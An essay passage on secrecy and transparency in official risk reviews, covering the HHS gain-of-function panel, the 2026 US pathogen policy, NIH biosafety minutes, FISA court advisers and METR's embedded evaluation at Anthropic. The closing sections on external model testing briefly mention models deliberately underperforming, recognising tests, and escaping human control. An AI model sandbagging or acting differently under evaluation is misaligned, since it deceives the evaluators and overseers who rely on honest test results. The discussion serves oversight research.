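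The guidance is weaker than that phrase suggests. It does not bind agencies, and it asks for transparency only about funded projects, so it gave HHS no reason to publish refusals. An official could argue that an entry in RePORTER was enough. That argument is hard to sustain for the two approvals because HHS published more about them soon after the complaints, and it could have released the same information when NIAID approved the funds.

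### The reasons officials gave

HHS and NIH gave several reasons for keeping the review closed. NIH told the auditors that it keeps reviews of unfunded proposals private to allow candid critique and discussion. This reason has some force for the panel, whose members had to judge work that another part of their own department hoped to fund. According to HHS officials, the fifth criterion required members to consider how well an institution had followed safety rules in the past, so a member who thought a famous laboratory careless had to be able to say so. One RAC member admitted to holding back technical points in front of an audience, which supports the concern that public review discourages candor.

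Officials also wanted to protect the ideas of researchers who had not yet been funded. HHS told GAO that it did not want to compromise intellectual property by sharing details of its assessments. Ordinary grant review is also confidential. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires its panels to meet in private. According to NIH's *Questions and Answers Table of Contents*, an archived guide for applicants, the agency keeps applications confidential apart from the title and abstract, and generally releases only funded ones in response to FOIA requests. A rival who read an unfunded proposal could use the applicant's idea.

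Security was another concern, because a proposal to make a virus more transmissible has to describe how the researchers would do it, and a frank discussion of a laboratory's defences would identify the weak ones. In January 2020 HHS asked the NSABB for advice on balancing security against public transparency in this field. At a 2024 hearing, printed in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Risky Research* (2025), Senator Gary Peters warned that such work often includes information that could be devastating in the wrong hands.

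The last argument for confidentiality was the reviewers' safety. The panel's chair, Chris Hassell, told the auditors that confidentiality protected members' privacy and "personal vulnerabilities" as well as the integrity of the review. HHS officials said that agency staff had received threats over their perceived involvement in gain-of-function research. U.S. Right to Know attributes the statement about threats to Hassell and reports that the auditors did not receive the threats themselves. However, Mary Denigan-Macauley, who directed the audit office's public health work, mentioned that Anthony Fauci, then head of NIAID, had testified about death threats.

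### Hiding the members' names

Of these grounds, only the threats directly support keeping names secret. Reviewers can be candid even when their names are public, as ordinary grant review shows. Inglesby and Lipsitch point out that NIH publishes the rosters of its review committees, although the committees meet in private. Applicants know who may have criticised them but not who said what, and NIH evidently considers that enough protection. A list of names would not reveal a research idea or a dangerous method either.

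HHS had good reason to take the threats seriously even if it could not document them for the auditors. A civil servant who reviews one virus proposal has not chosen a public role, and might refuse to serve if it meant being harassed at home. But the secrecy probably began before the threats that followed the pandemic. In a paper published in January 2020, Inglesby and Lipsitch had already complained that HHS had never described who took part in the reviews.

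Threats from the public also do not explain why HHS withheld the names from government investigators. GAO reported that the lack of information about the panel's composition "impeded our ability to assess" whether it had the right expertise, but it did not confirm that HHS refused to provide the names. That account comes from Denigan-Macauley, who told U.S. Right to Know that the auditors had asked for them several times. According to the same article, Hassell at first also refused to give the names to the congressional committee that oversees HHS, and later provided some of them in confidence. HHS could therefore have offered the auditors confidential disclosure too.

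HHS could also have told the public a good deal about the panel without naming its members. It had listed the disciplines the panel should cover, but not the qualifications members needed or the agencies they came from. Its internal procedures were unclear about how the chair selected members, how HHS appointed the chair, and how long the chair served. NIH publishes selection criteria for its grant reviewers. These details would have let outsiders judge whether the panel was competent, and whether the agency that wanted to fund the research dominated it, without exposing individual members to threats.

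One name did become public. The agenda for NSABB's January 2020 meeting lists Hassell as the speaker on the HHS framework and on "public transparency regarding funded projects" (NSABB, 2020). Having a named chair answer for an unnamed panel's decisions is a reasonable compromise where the threats are real, but it works only if the chair can explain particular decisions as well as the general procedure.

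### Hiding the discussion

The case for keeping the discussion private is much stronger. A single transcript would show who had criticised whom and would in effect contain the unfunded proposal. It could also contain the method for enhancing the virus. GAO acknowledged the "sensitivity and intricacy" of the reviews and did not recommend open meetings. It asked HHS to share non-sensitive information about the members' expertise and how they applied the criteria.

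Inglesby and Lipsitch go further and want the substance of the deliberations published. They reject the comparison with ordinary grants, where the main risk is that NIH funds the less useful of two proposals, so the public loses little if reviewers' comments stay private. An enhanced virus that escapes could kill people who had no part in the decision. They conclude that public safety should outweigh researchers' trade secrets, but they would let HHS omit details that could harm a researcher's competitive position, provided the decision remained transparent.

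Their argument weakens the case based on intellectual property. A researcher who asks the public to bear the risk of a pandemic can't expect the same privacy as one who studies fruit flies. Intellectual property is also a weaker reason for secrecy once the government funds a project, because NIH publishes the abstract and will generally release the application on request. But the concern about misuse remains, and the two critics share it. They warn that published sequence data would make it easier to reconstruct an enhanced pathogen anywhere in the world. Their argument also doesn't answer the claim by HHS and NIH that officials criticise proposals more freely in private. That claim is plausible, but the agencies offered no evidence for it from the panel's own work. On balance, the panel had good reason to meet in private, but weaker reasons for withholding everything the meeting produced.

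### Hiding the reasons for a decision

HHS gave one reason for approving the two bird flu projects, the lack of a safer method, which addresses only the fourth criterion. The department has not published its assessment of the third criterion, whether the benefits justified the risks, which is the question that had divided scientists.

None of the grounds for secrecy fully justifies this omission. The need for candour is a reason to keep members' discussions before a decision private, but a statement published afterwards need not attribute views to anyone. The statement could be unsigned, so it would not expose members to threats. The projects' general aims were already public because the projects had been funded.

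Security is a better objection. To explain why a safer method would not work, the panel might have to describe the unsafe one, and if it left out every sensitive detail, the explanation could become too vague to be useful. This is a reason to edit the statement, heavily for some projects, but much of what readers lacked was not sensitive. At a public listening session in April 2022, a biosafety specialist pointed out that practices vary widely between institutions and that it was unclear how the panel decided whether an institution could do the work safely. HHS officials told GAO that the panel examined the institution's record of following biosafety and biosecurity rules, and they could have told researchers the same thing.

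Confidentiality is harder to judge for refused proposals. Their researchers have the strongest claim to privacy, because the ideas are still unpublished and another funder may support them. But refusals are also the clearest evidence of what a panel will not approve. Because ASPR withholds refused proposals, the public does not know which pathogen the researchers in the 2024 case wanted to enhance or which of the eight criteria their proposal failed. HHS could name the criterion without describing the experiment. If the panel refused because a safer method existed, other laboratories would then know to look for one before applying. If it refused because the institution had a poor safety record, people living nearby would have an interest in knowing, and protecting the researchers' unpublished ideas would be no reason to withhold that information.

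## The case for closed meetings with a published account: US reforms since 2020

A panel that has good reason to meet in private may have weaker reasons to withhold what the meeting produced. One compromise is to keep the discussion closed and publish an account of it. The public would learn who sat on the panel, what it decided and why, but not what each member said. Most official proposals since 2020 for reforming US pathogen review take some version of this approach. The government has been slower to act on it, and the national panel it ordered in July 2026 is not required to publish as much as a university's own safety committee.

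### What the reformers asked for

In January 2020, Inglesby and Lipsitch made the most demanding proposal. They wanted HHS to publish its assessment of each enhanced-pathogen project's benefits and risks, including any dissenting views, before funding the project. The timing matters because scientists who learn of an approval a year later can no longer influence it.

Inglesby and Lipsitch also wanted most of the reviewers to come from universities or non-profit organisations, so that they did not work for the funding agency or its sister agencies. State or local public health authorities would have to approve each project, as they had for a maximum-containment laboratory in Boston, and either the NIH director or the HHS secretary would sign the approval. For privately funded work, Inglesby and Lipsitch proposed that journal editors consider a paper on an enhanced pathogen only if its authors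 supplied the identities and qualifications of the project's reviewers, the risk and benefit calculations, and any dissents.

Bringing in university experts would normally have put the panel under FACA, a consequence the two do not discuss. FACA does not let an agency close a meeting just to protect candour. HHS could have closed many sessions to protect trade secrets, but a more independent panel would still have been harder to keep private than a panel of officials.

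The government's own biosecurity advisers were less critical. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (2023) found that the HHS review group appeared to have the right expertise, and that its process protected personal and proprietary information and "facilitates open discussion". But the board wanted the review to be more transparent, to win public trust.

In its January 2023 audit, GAO could not judge the members' expertise. A published list of their fields and qualifications would have let anyone check the board's more favourable impression.

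Congress had ordered the GAO audit in its 2020 coronavirus relief act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. Two of the resulting recommendations were that HHS define "reasonably anticipated" in the referral criteria and that it give researchers, Congress and the public non-sensitive information about who took part in its review, what expertise they had and how they applied the criteria. HHS could have followed the second recommendation without releasing a transcript or a proposal.

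### A policy overtaken the day before it began

In May 2024 the White House science office, OSTP, issued a new policy on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential and on "dual use research of concern", meaning research whose results could be misused to do serious harm. The policy was to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace it. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that the order left unclear whether the older policies still governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered.

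The order's aims included enforcement, audits and greater public transparency, but its first effect was to stop work. In June 2025, NIH suspended funding for dangerous gain-of-function projects until the new policy was in place. That March, members of the House and Senate had introduced bills for an independent board that would approve federal funding for high-risk life sciences research, a stronger power than the HHS panel had.

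The 120 days ran out in early September 2025. OSTP's replacement appeared on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

### The July 2026 policy

Under the new U.S. Government policy, researchers must state in writing whether a proposal involves dangerous gain-of-function research or could do so. An official at their institution certifies the application, and the funding agency checks the answer. If the agency wants to fund a "potential" project, the researchers and their institution's review committee write a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The ITPRB, the single national panel, then has 90 days to make a recommendation. It can take 30 days or less if the research is critical to national security or necessary for the response to a declared emergency. Law enforcement, intelligence and defence agencies and the State Department may contribute information.

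The policy goes further than the P3CO rules in disclosing who decides, because it requires the ITPRB to provide its members' names. But it does not specify who receives them. Publishing the names would end the practice of withholding them, which GAO and others had criticised, while giving them only to the funding agencies would change little for the public. Officials worried about threats could also cite another clause, under which the panel must keep sensitive information about identifiable people out of its public report.

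The panel must report publicly on its recommendations once a year, so a laboratory could be well into an experiment before the public learns that the panel cleared it. The policy does not require a list of pending cases, or require funding agencies to tell the public whether they followed the panel's advice.

The panel may publish its reasons, but the policy does not require it to, and a bare list of recommendations would comply. The published account must leave out anything that might compromise national security, the safety and security of research, confidential business information or legitimate intellectual property. The exception for the safety and security of research is useful because it covers dangerous methods that are neither classified nor commercially valuable, which do not fit well under the exceptions in FOIA and FACA. If officials read it broadly, it could also cover an institution's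 poor safety record.

The omission of reasons matters more because the rules are vague. According to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists, even some scientists who support tighter regulation fear that the wording will make it harder to determine which studies the government will fund. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy defines several categories broadly and that stopping this research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease centre.

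Under the policy, research has "the potential" for a dangerous outcome if experts would expect that outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", not merely think it technically possible. Competent virologists could easily disagree about whether a given experiment meets that test. Each recommendation will help settle what the words mean, as court judgments do for a statute, but only if the panel explains it. Researchers have a personal stake in knowing, because they can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report unexpected dangerous gain-of-function results.

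The policy does not require open meetings. It leaves the panel to write its own charter, procedures and criteria "consistent with applicable law", so any duty to open the meetings would have to come from FACA, if that Act applies.

Funding agencies had 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to establish the panel. By early December there appeared to be no public notice of its members or charter. The panel may still exist, because the policy does not tell agencies to announce it. Researchers have as much need to know as the public, because the suspension of federally funded potential gain-of-function research continues until the agencies have issued their guidance and the review system is in place.

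### Work the panel never sees

The P3CO panel saw only the four projects that NIH referred to it. The 2026 policy addresses this reliance on referrals more directly than it addresses secrecy. Agencies must send the ITPRB both positive and negative attestations from researchers. A negative attestation is a written statement that a project falls outside the rules. Each year the ITPRB may audit up to 25 per cent of the negative attestations, chosen at random, which could catch cases that nobody referred.

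However, 25 per cent is a maximum, so the panel could audit no attestations. It also does not have to publish how many attestations it checked or how many were wrong. Outsiders could learn a good deal from those two numbers about whether the system was working, and publishing them would not reveal any method, company or person.

The policy has limited reach over privately funded work. Institutions that take federal life sciences money must tell their main funding agency each year about any such gain-of-function research they conduct with other money. The agency passes the information to the White House and may treat it as proprietary. The policy strongly encourages, but does not require, institutions with no federal funding to set up similar oversight.

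Purely computational research is largely outside the policy too. The prohibition does not cover developing software or models, or using them to design a new biological agent, unless the work involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent in a laboratory. The ITPRB would therefore have no role in deciding whether a developer could release an AI model that designs viruses, though it might later review an experiment based on one of the designs. OSTP is to convene a group of agencies to monitor the overlap between biology and AI, but the policy does not require the group to publish anything.

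### What the agencies told officials but not the public

In January 2026, six months before the new policy, GAO completed a second audit, *High Risk Research* (2026), on how HHS agencies review the risks of pathogen research generally. It covers NIH, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FDA and ASPR. The auditors found that all four had procedures for assessing risks and safeguards that were consistent with federal biosafety guidance. They criticized the agencies for not publishing the results of these reviews, which the agencies had already collected and given to other officials.

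In December 2024, the agencies sent the President's homeland security adviser a report on the dual-use projects they supported, including the risks that reviewers had identified and the measures in place or proposed to reduce them. NIH told the auditors that each year from late 2017 to mid-2024 it supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects involving the pathogens and toxins covered by the dual-use policies. The FDA had not turned down any pathogen research because of its risks. The audit made these totals public.

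The agencies disagreed about publishing more. FDA officials said they did not share the information because nothing required them to. NIH and ASPR noted that agency websites already described some of their procedures. But officials at ASPR, which ran the secret panel, and at the CDC supported publishing general information about their reviews, such as how many proposals they had examined and how many they had rejected because of the risks. The CDC added that agencies should first consider security and private or proprietary information.

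HHS already publishes figures of this kind through the Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC runs with the Department of Agriculture to regulate laboratories that hold especially dangerous pathogens and toxins. The program's annual report gives the number of restricted experiments it reviewed and how many it approved or denied. Publishing the same totals for research that other parts of HHS fund seems unlikely to be dangerous.

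Totals can miss cases, though, depending on where the counting starts. When NIAID's review committee decides that a proposal needs department-level review, it lets the researchers go ahead with the review, remove or change the risky part, or submit a new proposal. Removing the risky part may be the best outcome for safety, but the case then never reaches the national panel and would not appear in its report. A full account would have to include at least the number of these cases.

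GAO recommended that HHS publish and regularly update the outcomes of its risk reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk, and the total number of higher-risk projects. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. It had responded the same way to the 2023 recommendations, which it had not implemented by December 2025. HHS told GAO that dangerous gain-of-function research was suspended, and promised transparency about the research and its safeguards once a new policy was in place. The policy that followed gives the national panel a yearly report but does not require the wider disclosure that GAO recommended.

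### Local committees have to publish more

While the national rules were changing, NIH made the committees that review experiments at each university, hospital or company more open. These institutional biosafety committees date from the RAC era and decide, among other things, what level of containment an experiment needs. The public could already request their minutes, but for meetings from June 1, 2025, institutions must post the approved minutes on their own websites and keep them there for at least five years.

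NIH's *FAQs About IBC Meetings and Minutes* explains that minutes need to record the major points of discussion and the committee's rationale for its decisions, but do not need to be transcripts or attribute remarks to individuals. Institutions may remove trade secrets, members' home addresses and details that would directly compromise security. They may not remove the names of committee members or lead researchers, or the pathogens used, where these are widely available elsewhere. NIH encourages institutions to let the public attend meetings but does not require it. NIH has also begun to publish the committees' membership lists itself.

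Minutes of this kind can show whether a committee reads its applications and what has gone wrong in the laboratories, without revealing how any member argued. In January 2026 the committee at Main Line Health (2026), a Pennsylvania hospital system, considered a protocol for work with weakened poliovirus strains. The application did not name the cell lines or give the virus concentrations, and one section was incomplete, so the members concluded that they could not assess the risk and sent the protocol back for major revision. The same minutes record that a cleaner had been hurt by a needle that someone had thrown into the wrong kind of waste bag.

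They also show that the members feared publication might let someone misuse the names of staff. The members agreed to use initials in future minutes and to amend the ones already posted, though the minutes recording this decision still give their full names. NIH's guidance does not allow institutions to hide members' names in this way, and the initials would conceal little if the committee's membership appears on NIH's own list.

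NIH proposed to go further in August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) set out a draft biosafety policy to replace the guidelines that grew out of the RAC's work. The policy would extend coverage from genetic engineering to nearly all laboratory research hazardous to human health, at any institution that receives NIH money, regardless of who funds the project. Each committee would need at least two members from outside the institution to represent the surrounding community. The draft encourages open meetings but, again, does not require them.

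NIH's proposed changes would make accidents much more visible. People now have to file a FOIA request to read the incident reports that institutions send to NIH. NIH (2026) proposes that institutions post every report on a public website, including those on minor incidents that never go to NIH. For serious incidents, they would also have to post NIH's final response. NIH would publish a yearly summary so that readers could see trends.

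The draft would also let institutions voluntarily report near misses in confidence to a new National Biosafety Data and Safety Analysis Center, which would remove identifying details. NIH could not use these reports to punish anyone unless the incident had led to an infection or a release into the environment. The proposal makes accidents public but protects reports of near misses, on the assumption that people will be more honest about them in private.

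The minutes would also have to follow a template that NIH (2026) published with the draft. The table compares what the national panel must publish with what local committees must publish, under the current rule and the draft.

| Item | National panel (July 2026 policy) | Local biosafety committees |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Panel must provide names, but the policy does not specify to whom | Names in the minutes |
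| Votes | No requirement | Numbers for, against and abstaining (draft) |
| Discussion | No requirement | Major points, without attribution |
| Reasons | No requirement | Rationale for decisions |
| Timing | Once a year | Once the committee has approved the minutes |
| Accidents | No requirement | On request now; posted online under the draft |

Some of this difference is justified, because the national panel will see the riskiest proposals and even a short summary of its discussion could suggest which experiments would work. Publishing members' names or vote counts would not carry that risk. The draft would also let a single committee member approve some low-risk experiments, and the minutes would need only to list those approvals. It therefore requires a fuller account of riskier work, whereas the national rules require the least explanation for the most dangerous work.

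Both systems will operate inside the same institutions. The July policy requires institutions that propose potential gain-of-function research to set up a separate review committee, and encourages them to include members of the biosafety committee. It suggests non-disclosure agreements to protect sensitive information. A biologist could therefore serve on both a biosafety committee that posts its minutes online and a review committee whose discussions are secret, possibly reviewing the same laboratory.

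### Reasons written afterwards

The main weakness of a published account is that the people who made the decision write it. A panel might approve a project after ten minutes of inattentive discussion, and a staff member could then write a careful paragraph under each criterion. Readers could not tell that account from one written after two days of argument.

In 2016, an NIH committee considered whether proposed coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology fell under the funding pause. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, based on government emails the group obtained, reports that members privately discussed whether the work needed stricter scrutiny, then relied on assumptions and let it through without deeper checks. The group campaigns against secrecy in this field, and its reading of the emails is hostile.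 Even so, a short official statement that the committee had considered the risks and seen no need for further review could have been accurate while omitting everything the group found troubling.

Supporters of the middle position can reply that outsiders can judge a panel's reasons without hearing its discussion. If a panel approves an experiment because no safer method exists, a virologist who knows of one can point it out. Such scrutiny works only if the reasons are specific and published in time. HHS's explanation of the 2019 bird flu approvals covered only one criterion and came too late. A panel that had to address every criterion before funding began would find it harder to hide a thin discussion. Publishing dissents, as Inglesby and Lipsitch proposed, would also help, because a member who thought the panel had skipped a check could say so in print, anonymously if necessary.

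Opening the meeting would not entirely solve the problem. The RAC approved its first gene therapy trial in front of reporters, but the minutes do not record why one member voted against it.

But outsiders cannot correct facts they never see. If the panel knew that a laboratory had a history of accidents and left this out of its published reasons, readers could not notice the omission. Catching it would take a record made at the time and an independent person able to compare it with the published account. Local committees must already keep such a record, and the draft NIH policy would have them approve it by their next meeting, while members still remember what they said. The July 2026 policy does not require the ITPRB to keep minutes. It requires funding agencies to keep records for White House audits, but these cover the researchers' attestations, not the panel's deliberations. Unless FACA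 applies or the panel's charter requires minutes, an auditor might have no record to check its published reasons against.

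## The case for letting vetted outsiders see what the public cannot

Supporters of the fourth position want a vetted outsider to check the published account of a closed review against the confidential record. GAO did something close to this for P3CO review. Its auditors worked with information that HHS had not published, and they also reported that they could not learn who sat on the panel.

The value of giving vetted outsiders confidential access depends on the terms. If the organisation under review picks the outsider, it can pick a lenient one. If it also decides which documents to hand over, even an honest outsider may reach too favourable a conclusion. Someone has to remove trade secrets and hazardous details before publication, and whoever does this could also remove embarrassing findings. Two rights limit such abuse: the outsider may say that something is missing and whether it mattered,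 and may publicly disagree with the organisation's own account. Without these rights, an outsider could know that an official report is misleading and be unable to say so.

### Advisers to a secret court

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules on US government requests to monitor suspected spies and terrorists. It sits in secret and usually hears only the government's lawyers, since a target who knew about the request could evade the monitoring. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the court had let the agency collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress responded with the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, which created a standing group of outside advisers called amici curiae, or "friends of the court". The presiding judges of the court and of its appeal court choose at least five people, who must be eligible for a security clearance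 and have expertise in fields such as privacy, intelligence collection or communications technology.

The court must appoint an adviser when a request raises a novel or significant question of law, unless it finds an appointment inappropriate. It may appoint one in any other case. The adviser sees the application and whatever else the court considers relevant, and can argue against the government before the judge. But the adviser cannot appeal and has no right to tell the public about the case. Outsiders learn of the argument only if the government declassifies the court's opinion. The Act requires intelligence officials to review significant opinions and release as much of them as practicable. The courts' administrative office must also publish the names of the advisers appointed each year and any findings that an appointment was inappropriate.

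In 2018 advisers argued that the FBI's rules for searching certain surveillance data broke a new requirement to keep records of searches about Americans. The court agreed that October, and the appeal court upheld the finding in July 2019. The public learned of it only when the government released redacted opinions in October 2019, a year after the advisers had helped to change the outcome.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court calls on outside advisers mainly for new legal questions, so they will rarely be there to catch a misstated fact in a routine case. No adviser took part when the court approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the applications. The court then appointed David Kris, a former head of the department's National Security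 Division, to assess the FBI's plans to improve, and Kris called them insufficient in a published letter.

### METR at Anthropic

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier models, is in almost the opposite position. It can address the public, but no judge has to answer its arguments, and it works by invitation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

METR's terms have improved a good deal. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its early tests of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 as informal pilots under non-disclosure agreements, which gave METR no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. In October 2026 METR was still publishing work done under restrictive terms. Anthropic could veto or redact one review that month, though Anthropic removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section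 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). It said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything, because some information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, and Anthropic kept the power to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic gave up the power to veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

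METR's most important work there so far was a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026).

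In a result that appeared on November 5, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can check part of the evidence for this estimate. On a composite of many benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers have much less evidence with which to check METR's guess that AI itself accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up.

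The notice at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why vetted outsiders should see what the public cannot. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it cut confidential details that might help rival developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, so it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some items were hard to describe without giving them away.

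That right is worth having because, without the notice, a reader would have taken the benchmark scores for the main support of the 80 per cent estimate. The notice makes clear that readers must take a lot on trust. Brinsa quotes METR's admission that they had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

METR's second publication that day made better use of its access. Anthropic had published a risk report in August and given METR a private version, so METR could compare the two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It considered this more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

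The public statement was therefore not false, but it left out how close the call was. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR had concluded the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public could not have learned this from the published report.

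Six employees of METR, a private charity, can see the redacted information, but nobody outside can check METR in the same way. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of the British House of Commons, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. On December 4, Pip White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White (2026) accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

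### Publishing evidence as well as verdicts

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody yet has settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so an auditor has little to verify. Cotra therefore thinks outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, rather than aim only for a trustworthy verdict. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators were not lying, but could judge for themselves what the evidence meant. Rival companies could learn from each other's practices, and scientists could tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one.

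Anthropic's redactions kept the November assessment well short of this standard. The usual burden of proof makes such an outcome likely. *Total research transparency would be nice* complains that evaluators have to justify in advance every piece of information they want to publish. Under FOIA, at least on paper, a federal agency instead has to foresee harm before it withholds a record. An agreement could likewise require the company to give a reason for each redaction, with a neutral person to settle disputes. The judge plays a similar role for the court's advisers and can decide what they need to see.

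### Testing a model that nobody shows

Part of the difficulty is what *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls a mutual privacy problem, in which the model's developer and the evaluator each need to know something the other wants to keep private. The developer does not want its model copied. The evaluator does not want the developer to see the test questions, because the developer could then train the model to pass, and because questions about weapons may themselves be hazardous.

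On March 27, 2026, CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier models, signed an agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes software for computing on data its owners cannot share. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research on testing AI systems while keeping the data, model or benchmark confidential. The partners will use OpenMined's program PySyft and its successors. In PySyft's basic workflow, an outside researcher writes code against mock data, the owner inspects the code and runs it on the real data, and the researcher receives only the approved result.

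The announcement does not commit the partners to a particular protocol. One established way to protect both sides uses a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on the program that will run the test, and on what it may output, such as a single score.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a fingerprint of it with a key that the manufacturer built in. Both sides check that this is the program they agreed on.
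3. The developer encrypts the model, and the evaluator encrypts the questions, so that only the enclave can unlock them.
4. Inside the enclave, the program puts the questions to the model and marks the answers.
5. The enclave releases the score and deletes the rest.

The score still reveals something, and repeated runs reveal more. Suppose a model gets 62 of 100 questions right. The evaluator drops one question, runs the test again, and the model gets 61 of 99. If it answers the same way each time, it must have got the dropped question right. By repeating this, an evaluator could recover the result for every question, so the two sides have to limit the number of runs or add random noise to the scores. Both sides also have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves.

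The method also cannot prove that the test was any good. A correct score is uninformative if the questions were badly chosen, and the model may have underperformed deliberately. The enclave cannot show that the developer later released the same model it supplied for testing. The developer could record a fingerprint of the tested model for someone to compare with the released one, but that person would need access to the released model's files. If the enclave outputs only a score, the evaluator cannot read the answers and may miss signs that the model recognised the test. Most of what METR did at Anthropic, such as interviewing researchers and comparing two versions of a report, could not be done in an enclave.

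### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

Access is of limited use if it leads to no action. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings. The researchers classed 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk.

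For 154 of the 179, or 86 per cent, the study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and attributed it to the finding. The study also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

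The 86 per cent would include cases where a company fixed a fault quietly or without crediting the evaluator, so it does not measure how often companies ignored a warning. Companies may stay quiet because describing a repair can draw attention to the weakness. But the figure does mean that the public usually cannot tell a silent repair from no repair. Vetted outsiders could go back and report whether the company had fixed the fault, without describing how. The researchers recommend formal mechanisms of this kind for response, verification and follow-up, modelled on those in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

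### Depending on the host

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges argues that METR is too small for the job, has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

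METR is funded by donations, not by the companies it assesses. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*. It took no payment for the Anthropic work, although the company gave it free use of its models. METR has also publicly criticised Anthropic. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the company had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". Based on other evidence, METR still agreed that the risk was very low. After Anthropic prepared changes to its report, METR published an updated review alongside the original so that readers could see its first assessment.

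The November assessment is weaker evidence of METR's independence than it looks, because Anthropic broadly agreed with its conclusions and a company about to sell shares to the public has little reason to hide that it is improving its products quickly. However, METR also published a less welcome finding, that Anthropic's risk report had understated the acceleration.

Even if no finding is suppressed, an evaluator who wants to be invited back may ask for less or soften a sentence, and outsiders would not know. The risk grows if companies can choose among evaluators. Anthropic has also engaged Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses adopt AI and so has more to lose than a donor-funded charity from a quarrel with a leading developer. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or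 how they should report, and no settled way to fund them.

A legal right of access would help, since a company could not then withdraw access after a bad report. It would not be enough, because GAO works for Congress and still did not get the names of the P3CO panel's members. Anthropic would also draw public criticism if it expelled METR outright. Narrowing the access gradually, by declining one request at a time, would be much easier, and outsiders would notice only if a list of the refusals were published.

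## Do reviewers judge better when they are watched?

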